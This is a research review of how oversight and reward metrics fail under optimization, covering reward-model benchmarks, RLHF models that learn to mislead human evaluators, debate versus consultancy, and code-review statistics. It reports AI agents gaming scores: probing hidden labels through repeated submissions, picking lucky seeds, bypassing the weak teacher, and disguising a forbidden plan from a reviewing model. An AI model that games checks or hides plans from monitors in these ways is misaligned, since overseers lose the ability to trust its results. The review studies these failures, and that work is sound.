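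The 0.77 correlation is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics across many categories, and the highest of many correlations is partly luck. The test preferences and the final votes both came from Chatbot Arena. If its visitors overrate a certain style, a reward model that overrates it too will do well on both. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that when human approval is both the training signal and the test, failures in the two will be correlated.

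### Accurate reward models that train slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an output more likely to the extent that its reward exceeds the policy's current average. Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often, and two reward models both rank the good answer higher. If the first model scores the answers 0.9 and 0.1, the good answer is 0.4 above average. If the second scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the good answer is only 0.01 above average, and the update towards it is 40 times weaker.

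Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the outputs that the policy currently produces. They prove a lower bound on the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the target by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, so variances should be compared only between reward models on the same scale.

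A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly can improve it faster, if it scores one good output far above all the others. This proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may give one policy's outputs very different scores and another's nearly the same score. This may be one reason the base model mattered so much in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

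Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of outputs, so reward variance does not affect it, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This may help explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing the gold standard's scores together without changing their order. The sixth proxy was 100% accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11, while the other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. Training on the sixth proxy raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate ones.

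After one pass through the data, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy correlated with the gain at 0.94. There were only six proxies, and one was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

The theorems are about how fast the target rises, not how high it gets. With continued training on an imperfect proxy, the gold score levelled off sooner than it did in training on the gold standard itself, and it sometimes fell. Training with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold score with less KL divergence. A developer with a small training budget might therefore prefer a less accurate reward model with more variance, but that choice could be worse for a long training run.

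### Test pairs that length gives away

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested whether better test pairs would make accuracy more predictive. They compared 16 test designs on 14 reward models for mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong. For each reward model, they plotted the proxy and gold scores under best-of-n and divided the area between the curves by the area under the gold curve. They call the result the degree of overoptimization, but it is positive whenever the curves differ, even if the gold score never falls. Measuring it takes over 500,000 model runs per reward model, so a test that predicts it with far fewer runs would be valuable.

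The mathematics pairs in RewardBench match correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from an early version of GPT-4. A reward model's accuracy on these pairs explained at most about 3% of the variation in the degree of overoptimization. One reason is that the human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could often pick the correct one by length. When each problem instead had three correct and three wrong solutions from a range of models, accuracy explained 94% of the variation for one policy and 84% for another.

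The designs that best predicted the degree of overoptimization were not the best at predicting PPO results. One of them explained 74% of the variation in those results, while a different design explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, but the evidence is thin. The two figures correspond to correlations of 0.86 and 0.91, and 14 reward models are too few to distinguish these reliably. The experiment also compared fixed designs rather than repeatedly revising a benchmark to raise its score. Kim and colleagues also offer the simpler explanation that strict accuracy suits best-of-n, whereas PPO depends more on a stable learning signal.

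### Was the score ever any good?

The length difference in the RewardBench pairs was there from the start, so the score could fail without anyone optimizing for it. A company with such a benchmark needs new test pairs without this flaw, and optimizing less would not help. If a score once predicted outcomes but stopped because developers built reward models to do well on it, its early results may still be valid, and new test pairs of the same kind could make it predictive again.

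To distinguish these cases, one can compare reward models whose developers pursued the score with those whose developers did not. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed more closely among reward models they had trained than among other developers' models. They take this as a possible sign that outside developers had fitted their models to the old version. But the outside models also differ from one another in more ways than the team's own models do, which alone could weaken the agreement.

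The negative correlation that Frick and colleagues found for RewardBench is harder to interpret, because they chose reward models that ranked highly on it. As in the earlier example with normal error, a correlation of 0.71 across all reward models would fall to about 0.38 among the top-scoring tenth. A study of nine reward models from that group would find a negative correlation roughly one time in six, even though the benchmark works well for ruling out bad reward models.

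An accuracy measurement can also become outdated even if nobody has optimized it, because strong optimization pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data (Wang, Tian et al., *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). The software company could check for this by having experts label a new sample of outputs after each round of training.

### Agreement between annotators

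Another way to score guidance is to check how often annotators agree. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability q, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 70% of the time, q is about 82%, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 82% of individual labels. The best judge in Frick and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of language models, matched 68.6% of the human votes. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the judge's errors without knowing how often the voters would have agreed.

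High agreement does not guarantee good labels, because people can share a bias. Suppose the longer of two responses is the better one in 70% of pairs. One group of annotators always picks the longer response, while another judges quality but makes random mistakes 20% of the time:

| Annotators | Agreement | Correct labels | Accuracy of a reward model with plenty of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer response | 100% | 70% | 70% |
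| Judge quality with random mistakes | 68% | 80% | Close to 100% |

Random mistakes average out over many labels, but a shared preference for length does not. Paying annotators for agreeing with one another would reward those who share that preference. This is an inference from the arithmetic. The flipped labels in Wen and colleagues' experiment imitate random mistakes, so the experiment does not test the effect of a bias that all annotators share.

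### False passes by automated judges

Some developers have a language model read the record of an agent's work and judge whether the agent succeeded. The judge's *false-pass rate* is the share of failed runs that it passes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this rate matters more than overall accuracy, because a false pass can lead to the release of a broken agent, while a false fail only leads to a retry. The paper's method repeatedly rewrites the judge's instructions and keeps the version that agrees best with known outcomes. On held-out customer-service tasks, the resulting judge had a false-pass rate of 11.5%, compared with 17.3% for a judge with generic instructions.

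The paper describes this as "roughly half as often", but it is a reduction of one third. The rates correspond to 6 and 9 false passes among 52 failed runs, and the two judges differed on only three runs. Quinn and colleagues report that the difference in overall agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). The same three runs account for all of that difference, so the evidence for a lower false-pass rate is equally weak.

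Even an accurately measured false-pass rate describes only the failures an agent makes now. Suppose the software company's agent succeeds on 30% of tasks, and the judge passes every success and 11.5% of failures. About 21% of the runs that pass are then failures. If the company trains the agent to imitate only the runs that passed, and the agent does so perfectly, its success rate rises from 30% to 79%. But the judge passes all of the remaining failures, so the false-pass rate rises from 11.5% to 100% and the judge can no longer be used to improve the agent. Quinn and colleagues use their judge to evaluate agents, not to train them, so their results do not show how closely a real agent would follow this pattern.

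## Experiments that measure the overseer's performance

Human judges' false-pass rates can also rise when training changes the outputs they check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check outputs that a model produced before and after training, on tasks with known correct answers.

### Human evaluators before and after training

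In the reading-comprehension task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelance platform Upwork could read the passage and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs. Ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Each comparison used 250 questions.

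Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained the comprehension model with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
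|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Comprehension, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly rose in any of the three. The evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

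The first two columns of numbers also show which mistakes became more common. Approving one more wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while rejecting one more correct output raises the error rate but lowers the approval rate. If correctness did not change, nearly all the extra approvals in programming went to wrong programs. On the same assumption, evaluators in the first comprehension run approved wrong answers in a further 10.8% of all cases and rejected right ones in a further 4.8%.

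For a software company, the programming result would mean that reviewers went from catching about 70% of faulty programs to catching 52%. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the drop was not due to less effort. A score based on a fixed set of planted faults would probably not have shown the drop, because those faults would have stayed the same while the model's own faults changed. This is an inference, since the experiment planted no faults.

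The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three comparisons, with p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on ten people. The false-approval rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per comparison.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Correctness then rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-approval rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect reward. The damage therefore came mainly from the imperfect reward, not from training itself. Yet the programming reward predicted human approval well. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts, while true correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. A reward that predicted approval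 more accurately would not necessarily have helped, because approval itself was a poor guide to correctness.

The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The experiment did not test whether more time or expertise would have prevented the rise in errors.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

In other experiments, judges became more accurate when AI models were optimized to win their approval. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks it questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on hard questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the stories but the judges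 could not, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by how often a judge chose the answer a model argued for, a measure that requires no knowledge of the correct answer. To make models more persuasive, they sampled up to 32 versions of an argument and had a language model pick the one most likely to convince the judge. In some runs, a model also criticized and revised its arguments. Making debaters more persuasive raised judge accuracy, but making consultants more persuasive lowered it, because optimization helped consultants more when they were arguing for the wrong answer.

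With GPT-4-Turbo writing the arguments and the best of 16 versions chosen each time, judges reached these accuracies:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The advantage of debate over consultancy was statistically significant for the human judges. However, they saw arguments at only this one level of optimization, so the evidence for a link between persuasiveness and accuracy comes from experiments with language-model judges.

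That link also combines the effects of optimization pressure and model capability. Persuasiveness depended most on which language model wrote the arguments, and a more capable model may both win more debates and explain the truth better. Judge accuracy also rose when one model's arguments were selected from more candidates, which is closer to a test of optimization pressure alone. But choosing the best of 16 is mild pressure, at most 1.84 nats per argument by the formula given earlier. For GPT-4-Turbo, 32 candidates gave no further gain, possibly because Khan and colleagues also made its sampling more random in that run.

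Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. They used language models as judges, most of them weaker than the debaters. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks, and stronger debaters raised their accuracy, though less than in the earlier work. Using best-of-n to select persuasive arguments had little effect, so the replication does not support the claim that selecting for persuasiveness helps.

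Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but it gave a small advantage or none when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and judges were just as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. Training a model on such approvals would reward right and wrong answers equally and reinforce the model's existing mistakes. Adding an opponent who argued against the chosen answer made judges slightly less accurate when the choice was right but much more accurate when it was wrong.

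Neither team trained its debaters. Kenton and colleagues mention promising 2023 results from Ansh Radhakrishnan, who trained debaters with reinforcement learning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, and found that language-model judges answered more accurately when they judged the trained debaters. They found no such improvement with trained consultants. These results support Khan and colleagues' finding under stronger optimization, but the judges were again language models. The case for debate over consultancy still rests largely on experiments from 2023 and 2024, the only ones cited in the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026).

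### What moved approval and accuracy together or apart

Part of the difference between debate and consultancy is arithmetic. Suppose a judge accepts a fraction a of consultants who argue for the right answer and a fraction b of those who argue for the wrong one. As each kind appears half the time,

approval = (a + b)/2

accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2.

If half of the consultant's answers are wrong, a judge who accepts all of them has an approval rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. At 80% approval, accuracy can be at most 70%, and each further point of approval lowers this ceiling by one point. Raising approval far enough must therefore lower accuracy, however the consultant wins that approval.

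A debate between two copies of a model has no such ceiling. The judge always accepts exactly one of the two answers, so average approval stays at 50% however persuasive the copies become. Optimization can only change which side wins, and it lowers accuracy only if it helps the side arguing for the wrong answer more than the side arguing for the right one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment was more like consultancy. Evaluators saw one model's output with nobody arguing against it, and training could raise their approval without making more outputs correct.

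The right side gained more from optimization in Khan and colleagues' debates, and their tests of the quotation system suggest that this was largely because the judge could trust the quotations. When models could argue but not quote, judge accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because it was easier to lie. When models could only quote, accuracy was higher than with quotations and arguments together. More persuasive debaters also used more genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without evidence the judge can trust, a debater on the wrong side could invent another version of the story.

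An opponent also presents evidence that a judge might not know to ask for. In consultancy, human judges most often made mistakes because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debate, the most common cause of mistakes was a weak argument from the debater defending the right answer, usually because that debater chose poor quotations.

These results suggest that if the software company had a second AI agent argue against releasing a change, that agent should have to produce something the reviewers can check, such as a failing test. This is an inference from experiments on reading comprehension. The requirement also wouldn't catch a fault that neither agent recognizes.

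### Metrics for comparing oversight methods

Accuracies from different experiments are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR), a metric from Burns and colleagues (2023), adjusts for this by comparing a result with a weak baseline and a strong ceiling:

PGR = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo as a judge scored 48% without help, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate recovered 27.6 points of the 44.5-point gap, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.62. Consultancy scored 54%, for a PGR of about 0.13.

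PGR depends heavily on the ceiling. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% without help to 88% with debate. If people who can read the story score 89%, PGR is 0.97, but if they score 100%, it is 0.70. Khan and colleagues cite 89% from earlier work as a lower bound, so the true PGR could be anywhere between these two values. A company could raise its reported PGR by choosing a lower ceiling, without improving its oversight.

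Sudhir and colleagues (2025) propose the *agent score difference*, which is how much more an agent scores on average when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one. If the difference is positive, the oversight method rewards honesty. If an agent scores 1 when the judge picks its answer and 0 otherwise, the difference is 2 × accuracy − 1 for both consultancy and debate between equal models. The human judges' accuracies give differences of 0.76 for debate and 0.56 for consultancy. Under this scoring, the metric contains the same information as accuracy, but the two can differ if the score depends on the judge's stated confidence.

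This difference is more relevant to training than PGR is, because it describes what the oversight method would reward. If the difference is zero, as it is when a judge finds right and wrong answers equally convincing, training on the judge's verdicts gives a model no incentive to answer correctly.

A third approach tracks how oversight changes as the AI system becomes more capable than its overseer. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes, Engels and colleagues (2025) study the probability of successful oversight as a function of this capability gap. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning. A player rated D points below its opponent wins with probability

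1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

or about 24% when D is 200 and 9% when D is 400.

Skill at overseeing, or at evading an overseer, doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as general capability, so Engels and colleagues plot a separate oversight rating against a general rating. In their model, the oversight rating stays flat while a system is too weak for the task, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the system has mastered the task. For example, if the two sides are evenly matched at equal general capability, and each 100 points of general capability add 50 points of oversight rating on both sides, then an overseer 400 points behind in general capability is only 200 points behind in oversight rating. It succeeds 24% of the time, instead of the 9% expected if it were 400 points behind in both. The curve describes existing systems, so the slopes would have to be measured again if training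 changed how well the system evades oversight.

### AI agents that searched for a higher PGR

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test of what happens when someone optimizes a score of guidance. AI agents searched for ways to train a strong "student" model with 4 billion parameters using only labels from a weak "teacher" with 0.5 billion. The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), with the teacher's accuracy as the baseline and the student's accuracy after training on correct labels as the ceiling. If the baseline is 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the teacher's labels bring the student to 75%, PGR is 0.75.

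The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their results. They reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR score each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat inflated.

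Better evidence comes from applying two of the methods to mathematics and code, with only their settings changed. The highest-scoring method worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, and those were much worse for code. The researchers also tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that the signal they extracted from the base model was too weak, not that the method cannot work at that scale.

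These results show that an improvement in PGR can carry over to a new setting fully, partly or not at all, depending on the method and the setting. They do not show overoptimization, because nobody measured the target falling while PGR continued to rise.

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that the researchers had not predicted:

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could label solutions without using the teacher.
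- On code, they wrote tests and ran the solutions, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.
- They changed a single prediction and checked whether PGR rose or fell, which revealed the correct label for that example. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
- They trained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best.

The last of these can raise PGR even if the method does not improve. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 16 seeds then scores about 1.8 points above average. If the gap between baseline and ceiling is 20 points, this adds 0.09 to PGR.

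Running the code is more damaging to PGR as an oversight metric. PGR is supposed to measure how much a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor, but an agent that tests the solutions itself can get a high PGR even when the supervisor contributes nothing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore used mathematics and code only to check methods found on the chat data. A harder test set of the same kind would not have solved this, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on harder problems.

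Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks. Mittal and Gupta found the same weakness in their sealed audits.

### Agents that searched for higher safety scores

Later work applied automated search to the behaviour of the trained model. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covering ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and power seeking. Its score rates an AI model rather than the model's overseers, so it is not an oversight metric. But the experiment also evaluated the agents' methods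 on tests the agents had not optimized for, so it is informative about optimizing a measurable proxy for safety.

Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. This measure has the same form as PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents optimized the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. For example, closing 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another gives √(0.64 × 0.25) = 40%. Making no progress on one benchmark gives an overall score of zero, so an agent could not score well by neglecting a benchmark.

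Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, training open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods closed more of the gap than the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates the true difference.

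The variety of benchmarks mattered because gains on a single benchmark largely failed to carry over to related ones. When agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but widened the gap by 11.9% on one related benchmark and closed only 2.0% on another. Three other teams each optimized a single jailbreak benchmark and raised their score on it, but the average change on the other jailbreak benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero.

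Optimizing one jailbreak benchmark also rewarded refusing everything. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on the benchmark, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the model answered 6% of harmless requests. The benchmark score did not count willingness to help, much as a catch rate alone does not count false alarms, so making a model less helpful was an effective way to raise its score.

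Chen and colleagues set looser limits on lost capability. They rejected a method only if the drop was statistically clear, which at their sample sizes meant roughly 11 to 13 points. The chosen methods lowered instruction-following for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account, in which optimization lowers whatever the score omits until it reaches a floor. The declines could also be an ordinary side effect of this kind of training, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

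Chen and colleagues tested whether safety kept improving as scores rose. They used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the leaderboard. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model rates the responses from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
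| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, the winning method was no better than the middle one, and the small difference between them is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures cannot show whether the benefit stops growing or only grows more slowly. The results show no sign of a large decline, although the lowest-ranked method for deception made the model worse than no training did, despite a slightly positive benchmark score.

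Chen and colleagues also searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed their proposals. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The rate was low partly because the agents submitted trained models, never saw test examples, and had their code checked by another AI model before training. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might produce worse results.

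In a final experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best attempt scored 65% on Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents optimized the Petri score in this run, whereas the main experiments used Petri as an independent audit. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the model's behaviour improved outside the test.

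## Observations of oversight measures in use

In these experiments, researchers knew the correct answers or had a separate audit, so they could check a score against a more reliable measure. Companies that use AI agents in daily work mostly have only the numbers their tools record, such as how many changes reviewers accept. These records can show how such a number changed, but they rarely show why, and they almost never show whether the thing it stands for got better or worse.

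### Code review under a mandate to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged *pull requests* per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it means accepting it into the shared codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 baseline of 21.2.

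The number of reviewers grew much less than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold between early 2025 and April 2026. For every 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, these shares imply that about 110 had no human review, compared with about 990 of the corresponding 3,100 in April 2026. Reviews with written comments rose from about 390 to 650, so people wrote more of them but covered a smaller share of pull requests.

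He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Neither figure can tell sound review from shallow review. A careful reviewer who finds a fault usually asks the author to fix it and then merges the corrected version, while a careless one merges the faulty version straight away. Both changes count as merged. A revert also requires someone to notice the fault after release, which is less likely if nobody read the code closely in the first place. An invented example with 1,000 merged changes shows how two very different companies can end up with the same revert rate:

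| | Careful review | Shallow review |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a harmful fault | 50 | 50 |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 40 | 10 |
| Faults released | 10 | 40 |
| Released faults that someone notices and reverts | 8 | 8 |
| Released faults that nobody notices | 2 | 32 |

Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, so He and colleagues looked for later bug fixes. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Developers who submitted AI-written changes therefore seem to have been busier in general. The data could not link a fix to the lines it repaired, and He and colleagues call this result only suggestive. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that their measures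 miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. That seems right to me: the study shows that people looked at less of the code, but not whether harmful faults got through more often.

The mandate put pressure on output and set no target for review. It may still have encouraged approvals indirectly, since only merged changes counted, but the study cannot separate this from the effect of volume. The time from first commit to merge also improved after a peak in 2025, when the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours. Among changes with a written human review, the same threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure recovered because more changes skipped written human review, and faster reviewing had little to do with it.

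Studies of public code give a mixed picture of how closely people review AI-written changes. Across repositories from 224 organizations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. Human comments per thousand lines also declined. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human-written ones. These findings are compatible because a long change can draw more comments in total but fewer per line. More comments can also mean either that reviewers paid closer attention or that they had more problems to point out.

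### Passed tests and maintainers' judgement

Automated tests are another common substitute for review. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, counts an AI-written fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. In March, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of these projects whether they would merge such fixes. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models without knowing who or what had written each one.

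They also judged 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, and roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Because the 68% comes from only 47 fixes, its sampling error would allow a gap of anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, so the gap is well supported but its size is less certain.

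Some rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which the tests do not check. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that they cannot write acceptable fixes.

The tests may have omitted these qualities from the start, so the gap does not show that competition among developers made the benchmark less informative. The reward-model benchmark whose correct answers were recognizable by length was also flawed from the start. A gap that widened over time would be better evidence that competition had an effect. METR found that adjusted acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Adjusted acceptance improved rather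 than declined, so the study contains no evidence of overoptimization.

Maintainers' decisions are themselves a proxy for good code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 attempts by AI agents to make software run faster. In one case, an agent claimed to have cut a function's running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Maintainers merged the change within 1.1 hours, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

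Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered what the agent had claimed, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover. Of 23 rejected fixes they could run, only six delivered what the agent had claimed. The difference between the two groups does not prove that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones, because Qi and colleagues selected and tested the groups differently.

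The merge rate rose from about a third to 70% as an agent built up a record of accepted work in a repository. Maintainers may have learned which agents deserve trust, or they may have stopped checking agents they knew, and either would raise the rate.

### Planted defects in AI code review

A small test can mislead even when a planted defect provides a known answer. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared four AI review pipelines on eight pieces of code, each with a planted defect. Each pipeline reviewed each piece three times, making 24 attempts per pipeline. One pipeline found the defect in 22 attempts and another in 14. This difference would be statistically significant (p = 0.017) if all attempts were independent.

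The repeated detections were not independent, because a pipeline that found a defect once usually found it all three times. When the results were compared by piece of code, the leading pipeline did better on five and tied on the other three. If the pipelines were equally good, the probability that the same one would do better on all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. Kwon therefore withdrew the claim that the pipelines differed. In the first round, two pipelines with identical prompts found 15 and 20 defects, so chance variation could be as large as the effects under study.

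Kwon also describes how a review tool can appear more accurate by reporting less. Suppose a tool flags 20 problems, of which 12 are real, so its precision is 60%. If it drops the ten flags with the lowest confidence, and three of those are real problems, its precision rises to 90% but its report omits three real problems. Kwon is the preprint's only author, and did not test human reviewers or optimize a catch rate. The preprint is mainly useful here as a warning about sample size. A company that plants eight faults and tests each one three times has evidence about eight faults, not 24.

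### Approval and interruption rates

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Users evidently read some requests, though plans may also need correction more often than commands do.

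Each approval request interrupts users' work, which gives them a reason to approve quickly even though nobody scores them on their approval rate. The approval rate is also a weak measure of attention when dangerous requests are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects every dangerous command and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99.9%, while a user who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%.

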